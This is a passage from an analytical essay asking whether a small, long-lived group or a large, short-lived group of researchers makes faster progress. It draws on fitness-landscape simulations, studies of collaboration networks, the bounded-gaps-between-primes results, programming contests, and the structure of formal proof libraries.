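At the opposite extreme, in a smooth landscape, each choice has a best setting that doesn't depend on the others, so a climber can make the improvements in any order. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* that a candidate d changes away from the peak then has d! direct uphill routes, which is over 3.6 million for ten changes. A crowd can instead test all ten changes in the same round and combine the ones that helped, so it needs one round rather than ten.

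Kaznatcheev's later paper, *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), called landscapes easy if evolution can find a local peak in a moderate number of steps, and hard if it can't. *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, a summary by the University of Oxford, where he was a doctoral student, compares a hard landscape to a maze and notes that it allows evolution to continue without end. That would suit the small fast group, which may never reach the peak but can keep improving for the whole million years.

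The essay *The computational complexity of progress* applies the distinction to technology. It argues that the laser took many brilliant ideas, but each followed logically from the last. But modern neural networks had to wait for video games to create a market for cheap graphics chips, which happened to be good at the necessary calculations. Such stories are easy to tell afterwards, and two of them can't establish which kind of landscape is more common.

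### Ideas that take one person decades

Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, think the most important theoretical research is serial. In their made-up example, a problem needs 1,000 person-years of work. People can divide 900 of these into five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. The large slow group can't finish any of those four pieces in its ten years, while the small fast group finishes the whole problem in 25 years.

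Some people argue that two researchers who each have their own promising vision are running separate projects, and neither finishes sooner because of the other. They cite Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, and think such work needs someone to withdraw for several years and rework the basic concepts. They also think a field may need a new generation, trained in the old concepts but young enough to replace those concepts. If so, ten years is too short, but even a million years may not help much if the same 1,000 people live through all of it.

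One researcher who has worked in academia guessed that between one in 200 and one in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers would make each other more productive on a new problem. By that guess, a member of the small group would have one to five good partners, while a member of the large group would have at least 100,000 but would have trouble finding them within ten years.

In a large group, only one person needs to finish. If 25 years is the average time, some of 100 million people will be lucky and finish sooner. How much sooner depends on the steps involved. Suppose the work consists of 25 insights in a row, and each takes a year on average but arrives at random. One person has about a 1 in 21,000 chance of finishing within ten years, so about 4,700 people in the large group would succeed. Good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many short steps, so if the work instead consists of 100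 insights that take three months each on average, there is only about one chance in eight million that anyone in the large group finishes within ten years. And if each of the 25 insights takes at least half a year to absorb, nobody can finish in less than twelve and a half years.

Others object that people may not know which serial projects are worth doing, and the large group would be good at finding out. Technology also often advances quickly in wartime, when governments put many more people to work on it, which suggests that engineering is easier to divide among many people than theory is. Supporters of the serial view largely accept this, but they say somebody has to work out the right framework before a crowd of engineers can be useful.

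The large group could also use most of its people to support a few. It could pick 1,000 thinkers and give each almost 100,000 assistants to look things up, explain unfamiliar mathematics and do chores such as cooking. If ordinary researchers spend only a third of their working time on the serial part of a problem, this would fit 30 years of progress into ten. That is enough to finish the 25-year pieces in the example, but far short of a million years of thought.

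## Who escapes local optima better, a crowd or a small group with time?

Suppose every researcher starts somewhere in a rugged landscape, climbs to a local optimum and stays there. If one starting point in a million leads to the highest peak, 1,000 climbers have only about a 0.1% chance that any of them reaches it. Among 100 million climbers, about 100 should reach it, and at least one almost certainly will. The small fast group's million years don't help here, because its members do nothing new after their first climb.

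Now let each member of the small group drop her old ideas every 30 years and start again at a random place. A million years has room for about 33,000 climbs per person, so the group makes about 33 million starts. If q is the chance that one start leads to the highest peak, the chance that at least one of S starts does so is

1 − (1 − q)^S ≈ 1 − e^(−qS).

| Chance that a start leads to the highest peak | Small group, no restarts | Small group, restarts every 30 years | Large slow group |
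|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 28% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 3.3% | 9.5% |

With restarts, the two groups are nearly equally likely to reach the highest peak if each climb has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Even when the peak is much harder to find, the large group is at most three times as likely to reach it, and only because its members spend ten years on a climb while the small group's members spend 30. If ten years are enough for a climb, the small group could restart every ten years too, which would give it 100 million starts and the same chance as the large group. If a climb takes longer than ten years, the large group can't finish one.

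The small group doesn't need to restart often. If each start has a one-in-a-million chance of success, starting again every 217 years would give the group a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in a billion years.

All of this assumes that the starts are independent, which is doubtful for long-lived researchers. Someone who has spent 30 years on one approach may well pick a "new" problem that suits the same approach. If only one restart in ten leads somewhere really different, the small group's chance in the top row of the table is still 96%, but if only one in 100 does, it falls to 28%. This is less of a problem for a small group whose members die and are replaced. With 40-year careers, it gets 25 million new researchers over the million years, though their teachers still influence where they start.

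The large group's starts may not be independent either. If its 100 million members belong to 1,000 schools of thought, and everyone in a school starts from the same place and climbs the same way, the group has only 1,000 different starts. Its chance drops to 0.1%, the same as for 1,000 people who never restart.

### Searchers who copy one another

Researchers also read each other's work and copy what succeeds, which can help them find good ideas or lead them all to the same local optimum. To study this, several physicists have used the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced as a model of evolution. (Kaznatcheev's result about local optima that are hard to reach was about the same model.) A candidate has N parts, each set to 0 or 1. Each part contributes a random number between 0 and 1, which depends on its own setting and those of K other parts, usually the next K in line.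 The candidate's score is the average of these contributions.

Fontanari and Rodrigues (2015), in *Influence of network topology on cooperative problem-solving systems*, give an example with N = 4 and K = 2. The candidate 0110 has contributions of 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, so it scores 0.275. Changing its last part would replace three of the four contributions, since two other parts also depend on that one. In general, changing one part replaces K + 1 contributions out of N, and the correlation between the scores of neighbouring candidates is

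1 − (K + 1)/N.

If K is 0, the landscape is smooth and has only one peak. If K is N − 1, any change replaces every contribution, so a candidate's score doesn't help predict its neighbours' scores.

In *Exploring NK Fitness Landscapes Using Imitative Learning* (2015), Fontanari had groups of simulated agents search landscapes of 4,096 candidates, each with 12 parts (N = 12). On each turn, an agent copies one part from the group's current best candidate with probability p, and otherwise flips one of its own parts at random. The search ends when any agent reaches the highest peak. Fontanari measured the total work as the number of agents times the number of turns each one took, just as person-years multiply people by years.

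When the agents never copied each other, the search took about 4,500 turns in total, whether one agent took them all or ten took about 450 each. This total stayed the same as long as there were far fewer agents than candidates. Unlike hill climbers, these agents flipped parts blindly and kept the result even when it was worse, so they couldn't get stuck, but they also learned nothing from what they found. On the smooth landscape, a climber who knew which changes were improvements would need only about six moves, since on average half of the 12 parts start out wrong.

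On the smooth landscape, five agents who copied whenever they could did best, needing about a fiftieth as much work as independent search. A higher score there always means more correct parts, so copying the leader never misleads them. Larger groups gained less because the leader has only 12 neighbours to explore, so additional agents repeat each other's tests. In Fontanari and Rodrigues's simulations, where agents copied half the time, a group of 1,000 was only about three times as fast as a group of 100.

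With K = 2, Fontanari's landscape had four local peaks besides the highest one. The best of them had 98% of the top score and was three changes away from the top. When ten agents copied 99% of the time, they typically stayed on that peak for most of the search and then suddenly jumped to the highest one. They got stuck because they were nearly identical. If one agent left the peak, the others were still there with a better score, and it returned by copying them.

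The landscape with K = 4 had 53 peaks. When agents copied 80% of the time, Fontanari could not find the highest peak with any group of more than 12. Smaller groups that copied at the same rate did better than independent searchers. Larger groups could at least match independent searchers if they copied less often, and the best rate of copying fell as the group grew.

Since one K = 4 landscape could be unusual, Fontanari repeated the test on four more. The computation needed varied a lot between them, but each had a best group size. Fontanari (2016), in *When more of the same is better*, then averaged over at least 1,000 landscapes of each rugged type and again found that moderately large groups got stuck. Giving the agents different tendencies to copy mostly prevented this. In these groups, the agents who rarely copied were the most likely to find the highest peak. But at the best group sizes,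 agents who all copied half the time did better than a mixed group. Variety therefore mainly made up for the group being too large in these simulations, though differences between minds could matter in other ways.

The large group could avoid the disadvantage these results seem to show by dividing into ten million teams of ten that don't talk to each other, while the small group could form only 100. Fontanari also found that search times on rugged landscapes varied more than in independent search, because some groups found the peak quickly and others got stuck for a very long time. When times vary this much, it helps to make many attempts and stop when one succeeds, as with Hogg and Williams's network-colouring runs. The large group can make ten million attempts at once, but the small group needs restarts to catch up.

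It's also unclear how the best group size would grow on a real problem. Fontanari and Rodrigues say it is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates, and so to the number of parts. If that rule held more widely, a problem with thousands of parts could occupy a team of hundreds or thousands. But these simulations had at most 22 parts, so they are weak evidence about problems that large.

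### When copying hardly helps

Later simulations made copying look less useful. *The surprising little effectiveness of cooperative algorithms in parallel problem solving* (Reia, Aquino and Fontanari, 2019) compared three cooperative methods with blind guessing on sets of 100 landscapes. In one method, agents copied the leader. The other two imitated evolution, with better candidates more likely to leave offspring, and one of these also combined parts from two parents. With N = 12 and K = 9, where the correlation between neighbours' scores is only one sixth, blind guessing matched or beat all three methods at every group size. The result was the same when the researchers stopped the search early and compared the best scores found so far.

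This result is weaker evidence against cooperation than it seems, because blind guessing is a reasonable method when there are only 4,096 candidates. With 100 parts there are more than 10³⁰ candidates, and a billion person-years of guessing would cover almost none of them. On smooth landscapes, the copying agents' advantage over blind guessing grew rapidly with the number of parts. It also grew on rugged landscapes when Reia and colleagues increased N and K together to keep the correlation between neighbours at two thirds. The simulations show that copying can fail on a small, very rugged landscape, but they don't show that researchers would do better to ignore each other.

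### Who should see whose results?

A group can also limit copying by limiting who talks to whom. Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated 100 agents on NK landscapes with N = 20 and K = 5. Each agent copied its best contact's whole solution if that was better than its own. Otherwise it tried a small change and kept it if it helped. Networks that spread information quickly did better at first, but slower networks ended up with better solutions. Agents in a fast network soon all had the same solution, while different parts of a slow network had time to improve different solutions before those spread to the rest of the group.

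Fontanari and Rodrigues found something similar for large groups, but not for small ones. They arranged agents in a ring and varied how many neighbours each could copy from. On a landscape with K = 4, groups of 20 to 2,000 agents did much worse than independent searchers if each agent had more than about 15 neighbours, and having fewer helped a lot. Groups of fewer than ten did best when everyone could copy everyone. Linking all the agents only to one central agent worked well for small groups but failed with more than about 30 agents, probably because once the central agent reached a local peak, it drew the others there.

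Moving people around is another remedy. Gomes, Reia and colleagues (2018), in *Mobility helps problem-solving systems to avoid Groupthink*, had agents wander around a square and copy the best agent nearby. On a landscape with 50 peaks, this movement could keep the group from getting stuck and let it outperform independent search at any group size. On the smooth landscape, it did slight harm because it broke up groups that were making good progress.

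Human experiments are less consistent. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people looked for oil on a desert map over 15 rounds. Players could see the results of the people they were linked to. Mason and Watts designed the maps to reward exploration, which should have favored slow networks, but fast networks did better. They attribute the disagreement with the simulations to the simulated agents' rules, which did not match how people decide when to copy and when to explore. Fifteen rounds may also be too few for a slow network to catch up, since Lazer and Friedman's fast networks also did better in the short run.

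*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) found the opposite in 16 data science competitions. Groups of data scientists tried to improve statistical models, and individuals adopted a new solution only if it was better than their own. Groups with slower networks consistently found better solutions. Improving statistical models is much closer to computer science research than searching for oil on a map, but simulations also predict that slow networks should win when people adopt solutions by this rule.

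In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) suggest that how people copy each other could explain the conflicting results. They found that slow networks did better when people copied their best-performing contact, and fast networks did better when people copied the most common solution. This makes sense if several people must adopt a solution before it can spread, because that leaves time for alternatives. It is less clear whether this explains the difference between these two experiments.

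A group of 1,000 with a million years is about as fast as a network can be, because everyone can hear about a result long before anyone has finished the next one. To get the benefits of a slow network, the group would have to keep some teams apart on purpose, perhaps for centuries. In a group of 100 million, news travels slowly compared with a ten-year career, so teams stay separate more easily. But if everyone reads the same few journals, the large group may behave more like the ring of agents with too many contacts.

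### Do real fields get stuck?

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to research fields after the early deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in those fields. Scientists who hadn't worked with them published about 8% more than such scientists did in similar fields whose stars were still alive. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

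This is fairly good evidence that the deaths caused the change, because the timing of a leader's death is unlikely to depend on whether the field was about to open up anyway. The study is less informative about why outsiders had stayed away. Few of the stars held editorial or funding positions that would have let them keep others out directly, so outsiders may simply have been reluctant to challenge a field's leader. The study also doesn't prove that the fields were at local optima. If they were, we would expect more highly cited work from outsiders after the deaths, but citations measure attention as well as progress. The scientists also all worked in the life sciences, not in mathematics or computer science.

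In the small group, a star who lives for a million years could discourage newcomers for that whole time. If she leaves, a group of only 1,000 people also has few outsiders to enter her field. The large group can't rely on its leaders dying either, since most of them will still be there after ten years. But it has many more people who don't work with the star and might ignore her.

A large field can also get stuck on its established work. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers per year, its most-cited papers were more likely to stay at the top, and a new paper was less likely to ever become one of them. They suggest that readers and reviewers with too much to read fall back on well-known work, so new ideas don't get enough sustained attention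 to compete.

The evidence about cause is weaker here, because nobody assigned fields to be large or small. Fields grew while search engines, funding and publishing habits were also changing, and any of these could have affected which papers people cite. A stable list of top papers might also mean that a field has found the right foundations and has no reason to replace them, as with calculus in mathematics. Still, if Chu and Evans are right about the mechanism, it would be a serious problem for the large slow group. At one paper per person per year, the group would publish 100 million papers in its first year, more than Chu and Evans's entire dataset contains. Its members would need to divide into fields small enough for a new idea to get noticed.

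### Are there fewer traps than the hills suggest?

The picture of a climber stuck on a hill may exaggerate how common local optima are. A climber has only a few directions to walk in, so it's easy to find a place where all of them lead down. A candidate solution to a research problem may have thousands of features that someone could change, and it is a local optimum only if none of those changes would improve it.

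Even on the most rugged NK landscape, where neighbouring scores are unrelated, local optima make up a smaller share of candidates as N grows. A candidate outscores all N of its neighbours with probability 1/(N + 1), which is about 8% for 12 parts and 0.1% for 1,000. The share falls much faster if K is a fixed fraction of N. When K is a quarter of N, it eventually falls as 1/N⁴. Reia and colleagues counted an average of 27 local optima among 4,096 candidates with N = 12 and K = 3, or about one in 150. With N = 21 and K = 6, there were about 3,075, but only one per 680 candidates. They suggest that the number of routes to the highest optimum that avoid the others grows very quickly, which would explain why these larger landscapes were easier for the cooperative methods.

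A researcher can also remove traps by considering larger changes. On the most rugged landscape with 12 parts, about 315 candidates are better than all their neighbours. If a climber also tests every pair of changes, each candidate has 78 alternatives instead of 12, and only about 52 traps remain. This takes 6.5 times as many tests per step, but the climber doesn't have to start again.

Even a landscape with few local optima can eventually trap everyone, because a climber keeps climbing until she reaches a local optimum rather than stopping at a random candidate. On the most rugged landscape, climbers get stuck quickly. Each random improvement halves the number of better candidates on average. After ten improvements, fewer than one candidate in 1,000 is likely to be better, so a climber with 1,000 neighbours may well have no better neighbour. More features help much more when neighbouring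 scores are related, because a good candidate is likely to have other good candidates nearby.

Improvements can also be harder to find in a space with many dimensions. If only one of 1,000 possible changes helps, a change picked at random will fail 99.9% of the time. A group that stops before testing most of the changes may wrongly conclude that it has reached a local optimum.

People themselves also rule out most of the dimensions. A team that has committed to a programming language and file format searches only among programs that use them, so a design can be a local optimum among those programs even if changing the file format would easily improve it. Escaping requires someone willing to redo the work that depends on the old choice, though it may not require a crowd or a million years. A member of the large group who spends eight years rewriting everything has two years left to benefit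 from it, while a member of the small group has almost her whole million.

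## Do mathematics and computer science behave like hill climbing?

Hill climbing works only if the score starts rising before the climber reaches the top. People improving an algorithm usually have a score like that, but people looking for a proof often don't. Inventing a concept changes which candidates are a single step apart.

### Programs, proofs and concepts

Algorithms fit the model best because researchers can often measure them with a number. For example, the school method for multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) needs about n³ multiplications, and computer scientists have spent decades looking for methods whose work grows as a smaller power of n. They call the limit on how low that power can go ω. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI claims to have proved that ω is exactly 9/4. If that's right, researchers know how high this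 hill goes. But ω only describes how the work grows for very large matrices. Speed in practice also depends on constant factors, memory and hardware, so the algorithm with the lowest power may not be the best one to run.

A proof is a list of statements, each of which must follow from earlier ones. A candidate could be any list of statements, and a neighbour could be the same list with one statement added or changed. The obvious score is 1 if the list proves the theorem and 0 if it doesn't. That landscape is flat almost everywhere, so a climber two steps from a proof gets the same score as one who is nowhere near. Mathematicians therefore make up other scores. They prove a weaker theorem and then strengthen it, or they split the problem into smaller claims and count how many are left. But they may reach a peak on these scores that is still some distance from a proof of the theorem they wanted.

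The model fits the invention of concepts worst. Nobody can score a new definition until people have tried to use it, and using it changes the space they are searching. A local optimum in the old space may not be one in the new space. For example, turning bubble sort into merge sort normally means rewriting nearly everything, but in a language with a built-in command for merging two sorted lists, merge sort is only a few lines long, so a programmer could get there with a few edits.

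A made-up example shows how much a concept can matter. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and there are ten options at each step, which makes 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. A new concept shortens the proof to ten steps, but the larger vocabulary gives 1,000 options at each, so there are only 10³⁰ sequences. A useless concept that added an eleventh option at each step without shortening the proof would multiply the original number of sequences by almost 14,000.

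People may also overestimate how often a problem needs new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes an AI-produced proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to require new concepts, but the AI found hidden connections between old ones.

### How the gap between primes shrank

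The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. It comes with a natural score, which is the smallest number H for which someone has proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most H. Before 2013, nobody could prove this for any H. Then Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, did it for 70 million. Polymath (2014), in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, recounts what happened next. (Polymath is the name that participants in a series of open online collaborations publish under.)

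A set of k whole numbers is admissible if, for every prime p, its members miss at least one of the possible remainders on division by p. For example, {0, 2, 6} is admissible, but {0, 2, 4} isn't, because its members leave all three remainders on division by 3, so one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3. Zhang proved that, for k = 3,500,000, every admissible set of k numbers has infinitely many shifted copies that contain at least two primes. H is therefore at most the width of the narrowest admissible set of that size, so others could improve his bound either by proving the same result for a smaller k or by finding narrower admissible sets.

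| Bound on the gap | What lowered it |
|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | Zhang's proof, with k = 3,500,000 |
| 59,470,640 | Small changes by several people over a few weeks |
| about 390,000 | A better function in one part of the proof, with k = 34,429 |
| 4,680 | Three months of work on every part of the proof |
| 600 | James Maynard's different method |
| 246 | About eight months of refining Maynard's method, with k = 50 |
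| 240 | Julia Stadlmann's combination of both methods, with k = 49 |

The participants did much of the work on Zhang's proof in parallel, splitting into five groups. Two worked on separate estimates of how evenly primes are spread, and a third combined these into a single estimate. A fourth turned that estimate into a value of k, and a fifth looked for the narrowest set of size k. Improvements at one stage passed to the next, and the bound fell daily for several weeks. The stages had to run in order, but there were few of them, and the participants soon automated most of the handovers with a database and a few lines of code.

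By the end of June, however, one type of estimate was the only major source of further improvement. More people working on the other parts would have made little difference.

Reading Zhang's 56-page paper slowed people down less than we would expect from the chain-of-steps model, because they began improving on it before they had understood all of it. The first improvements came from the opening two pages, and the bound had fallen a long way before anyone in the project finished reading the rest, about a month after Zhang's announcement.

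### A different hill

Maynard reached his bound of 600 by a different method, rather than by improving Zhang's. Science News' *Twin primes and prime bunches in mathematicians’ crosshairs* says Maynard revived a discredited technique, and Green (2014), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, calls his proof much simpler than Zhang's. It needs only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, an older result about how evenly primes are spread, instead of Zhang's harder estimates. So Maynard's proof came after Zhang's but didn't depend on it, and a large enough group might have found both at the same time.

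Terence Tao, one of the most active Polymath participants, independently found the same method at about the same time, so this doesn't show that a lone thinker beat the crowd.

Stadlmann (2026) points out in *Bounded gaps between primes* that the proof of the bound of 246 didn't use Zhang's estimates either. The project's first three months improved the bound by a factor of about 15,000, while Maynard improved it by a factor of less than eight. But Maynard could have proved the bound of 600 without any of the project's earlier steps. Measuring progress by the size of the bound can therefore give a lot of credit to work on an approach that people later abandon.

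The improved estimates did prove useful, but only twelve years later. They reach further than the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, but only for numbers with suitable factors. Maynard's method requires a function on a region of k-dimensional space that makes a certain ratio greater than 1, and a larger region offers more functions to choose from. Polymath's way of using the newer estimates enlarged the region in some directions but shrank it in others, and for pairs of primes the loss outweighed the gain. Stadlmann instead joined the original region and the altered one. Most of her progress didn't show in H, which doesn't change until the ratio for a smaller k passes 1. Her bound of 240 is the smallest improvement on 246 that the method allows.

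Was 246 a local optimum for those twelve years? It seems not to have been. OpenAI's *Improved Short Gaps Between Primes*, which credits an AI system with a bound of 186, notes that Polymath had suggested using the newer estimates to enlarge the region back in 2014. The obstacle was that the integrals looked too difficult to calculate when k was around 50. People knew of a promising direction but couldn't afford to test it. Stadlmann also stopped at 240 for lack of time and computing power. Charton, Hong and colleagues, in *A New Bound for Small Gaps Between Primes*, built on her work to reach 212, which took three days according to Chip's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026). (As of 7 September 2026, MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* knew of no independent verification of the complete new bounds.)

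Hill climbing with this method stops short of the twin prime conjecture, which requires a bound of 2. Polymath lowered the bound to 6 by assuming another unproved conjecture, and the method can go no lower. In Broughan's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, the number theorist Andrew Granville likewise says that a feasible plan for proving the twin prime conjecture still needs new ideas.

Everything from Zhang's announcement to 246 took less than a year and a half, so the large slow group would have had time for it. The wait for 240 was longer than ten years, but the work itself may not have needed that long. According to Chip, Stadlmann spent about two years on it. With more people, someone might well have tried the combination sooner.

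But this problem was unusually well suited to a crowd. Tao recalls that ten minutes of effort offered a chance to set a world record, which kept drawing him back to it from a project that would take months or years. Other Polymath projects stalled after promising starts. The first Polymath project, however, succeeded without a numerical score to improve. Its participants wanted an elementary proof of a theorem whose only known proof was difficult, and they had a convincing outline after six weeks.

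### Small changes and new designs in programming contests

Programming contests provide better statistics, since they record every attempt. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analyses 47,967 entries to 19 contests that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012. Each contest lasted a week and had about 120 participants on average. The problems were too hard to solve exactly in the time available, so entries could always be improved. The score depended mainly on how well a program did the task and how fast it ran. For most of the week, anyone could see and copy everyone else's code.

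Miu and colleagues measured how similar two programs were by doubling the number of lines they shared and dividing by the total number of lines in both. Two 100-line programs with 90 lines in common have a similarity of 0.9. Half of all entries had a similarity above 0.9 to the program that was leading when they were submitted. The researchers called modest changes to the current solution "tweaks" and new solutions that had little in common with earlier ones "leaps".

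Only about 6% of entries took the lead. There were two or three tweaks for every leap among all entries, but 16 tweaks for every leap among those that took the lead. On a normalised scale, the leaps that took the lead improved the score by 0.0033 on average, and the tweaks that did so improved it by 0.0003. Sixteen tweaks therefore gained 0.0048 for every 0.0033 gained by a leap, so tweaks contributed about 60% of the improvement.

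Leaps look better if we count the failures too. They made up only a quarter to a third of entries, so the average attempt at a leap gained 1.4 to 2 times as much as the average attempt at a tweak. But a new design presumably takes much longer to write than a small change, so the participants may not have done better by leaping more often. The standard deviation of the gains was more than five times the mean for leaps and seven times for tweaks, so a few large improvements account for much of the total.

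The distinction between tweaks and leaps is also less clear than it sounds. A leap gets credit only for its own improvement, even if it makes dozens of later tweaks possible. Successful leaps also drew on code from about three recent entries, compared with two for successful tweaks, which suggests that people often reused old code for a new purpose.

The contests were also surprisingly serial. In all, 2,399 entries took the lead, about 126 per contest, and 91% of them had a similarity of more than 0.5 to the previous leader. So about 120 people built chains of more than a hundred improvements in a week. They could do this because testing a program was quick and nobody had to understand all of the leader's code before changing a line of it. On average, a successful entry contained lines first written by 19 contestants, even though most people copied from only a few recent entries.

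But copying also made the programs more alike as each contest went on, and Miu and colleagues warn that the participants didn't necessarily find the best possible solution. A follow-up, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020), found that progress came mainly from people who switched between copying and innovating.

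These contests are about as close to hill climbing as research gets, which limits what we can learn from them about other kinds of work. The organisers set the problem and the scoring method in advance, so nobody could succeed by doing something entirely new, whereas in mathematics choosing the problem is often part of the discovery.

### How long are the chains in mathematics?

Mathematicians can now measure the serial depth of formal proofs. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and Mathlib is its largest library of mathematics. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) maps which of the library's 308,129 declarations (mostly definitions and theorems) use which others. There are 8.4 million links, but the longest chain is only 84 declarations long. The longest chain of files is 153, because a file has to import the whole of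 another file even to use one theorem from it.

We can put these numbers into Brent's formula for work and depth. If each declaration takes one person a month, the library is about 25,700 person-years of work with a depth of seven years. The large slow group finishes in about seven years and the small fast group in at most 33. If each declaration takes half a year instead, the depth is 42 years. The small group then finishes in at most 196 years, and the large group runs out of time. So the comparison depends on how long each declaration takes, which the library doesn't record.

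The length of the chain also depends on how people divide up their proofs. *FormaTheoria* (2026) reports depths for Lean proofs of two theorems about finite groups, 458 for the Bender–Suzuki theorem and 430 for the Feit–Thompson theorem, which are about five times the depth of all of Mathlib. The counting rules may differ, and a proof written as many tiny lemmas will have a longer chain than the same proof written as one long theorem. Even in the Bender–Suzuki project, half of the 30,298 declarations had a depth of two or less.

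Many of the links aren't what a mathematician would call mathematics. Lean inserts 74.2% of them automatically, and the second most cited declaration in Mathlib is the fact that everything equals itself. *Compression is all you need* (2026), which builds a different graph of the same library, cautions that Lean's design and the contributors' choices partly determine its structure. In Li and colleagues' graph, 43.9% of the links come only from proofs, not from the statements of theorems, so a different proof of the same theorem could have a much shorter chain, as Maynard's simpler proof of bounded gaps between primes suggests.

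Other omissions make the measured depth too small. Mathlib doesn't cover all of current research. For example, Morrison notes in *Bounded gaps between primes* that Mathlib lacks the sieve methods behind the results on prime gaps. Mathlib also leaves out failed approaches, but if researchers had to try and reject three approaches before they thought of a fourth, those three were steps too.

The library also does not preserve the order of discovery. Mathematicians used calculus for well over a century before anyone defined limits precisely, but in a formal library the definition of a limit comes first. Someone who knew only the library could not tell how long people took to find that definition, or whether they could have found it without first using calculus for a century.

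### What a computer check changes

Readers may need months to check an ordinary proof before anyone builds on it. With a formal proof, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. Other people then only need to check that the formal statement means what they think it does, and they can use the theorem without reading its proof.

Checking a proof can be very fast. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published what he said was a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, produced with the help of an AI system, along with Lean code. Portfolio's *Történelmi pillanat* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked it on his own computer and had seen confirmations from at least three other professional mathematicians. But Sutherland expects the field will need years to study the proof and understand how to apply it. Tao also said that understanding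 it would take time, according to UCLA Newsroom's *Has AI cracked a 167-year-old math mystery* (2026).

So a computer can check a proof for people but can't understand it for them. People can start almost immediately on an advance that only uses the theorem, but someone still has to read the proof if the advance reuses an idea from inside it, as Polymath did with Zhang's. Absorbing results faster helps the large slow group most, as in the chain-of-steps model. Computer checking also lets people rely on work by strangers, which matters more among 100 million people than among 1,000.

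A check covers only what is in the code. The Lean proof behind the bound of 186 assumes two established estimates and relies on numerical calculations that a separate program checks. MathWorld therefore describes it as a conditional proof.

Formal statements also let people prove steps in parallel, even when one step depends on another. Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues began formalizing the proof of the 246 bound by writing a plan that stated every definition and lemma precisely and listed the earlier results that each one used (*Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*). They used the plan to choose an order of work, but Lean lets people leave a gap where a proof should go, so with such a plan someone can prove the last lemma while others are still proving the first. With enough people, a hundred-step chain then takes no longer than its slowest step. This works only because the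 statements are known beforehand. When mathematicians are discovering something new, they often don't know what the next lemma should be until they have proved the previous one.

### Collecting novelty instead of climbing

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley have a more basic objection to treating research as hill climbing. They think a score based on an ambitious goal often leads the searcher the wrong way. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that writing a good score is much like knowing the intermediate steps in advance, and that anyone is less likely to know those steps as the goal becomes more ambitious.

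A maze shows the problem. If a robot's score is its distance from the exit, a search for better scores favours robots that head straight for it, even if that takes them into a dead end. The right path may start by leading away from the exit. Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and rewards robots for doing something new. It finds the m earlier behaviours most similar to the robot's and averages the distances to them:

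novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ)/m.

Once several robots have reached the dead end, going there again earns little reward, so the search moves elsewhere. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) reports that Lehman and Stanley used this method on two robotics tasks designed to mislead a hill climber, and found good solutions faster and more consistently than by rewarding progress.

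Research, however, has far more possibilities to explore than a maze. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (2017) warns that when there are many possible behaviours, novelty search can spend most of its effort in regions that never lead anywhere useful. Several later methods therefore combine novelty with an ordinary score. Mathematics is an extreme case, because a computer can print new, correct sums forever without producing any that interest anyone.

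Someone also has to decide what counts as different. Robots in the maze could be compared by their final positions or by their whole paths, and the choice affects how well the search works. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that if we choose the measure that produces the best robots, we bring back the goal we were supposed to give up. Mathematicians do something similar when they judge which new ideas are interesting, though their judgement is a vague score that can change as they learn more.

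If Lehman and Stanley are right, the large slow group could explore many more directions, but only if its members knew what the others were trying. Otherwise, millions of them might have the same idea in the same week. The small fast group could compare each idea with everything it had already tried, and it would have time to follow a long series of stepping stones. Bounded gaps only partly fits their account. A search for better scores might have passed over the technique Maynard revived, but Tao found the same technique while working on a project whose stated aim was to lower the bound.

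## What happens when more people are added to real research?

People who work side by side repeat some of each other's work, and in a large field they may overlook new ideas. Economists usually sum up all such losses in a single number, the parallelization exponent λ:

effective research per year = (number of researchers)^λ.

Doing twice as much research takes twice as many people if λ is 1, and four times as many if λ is 0.5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses λ = 0.75 to estimate how much AI researchers might speed up technological progress. At that value, hiring 100 times as many researchers has the same effect as making the existing ones about 30 times as fast.

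Extra years don't suffer from this loss, so the small fast group comes out ahead whenever λ is below 1. Multiplying each group's yearly research by its number of years and dividing one total by the other gives

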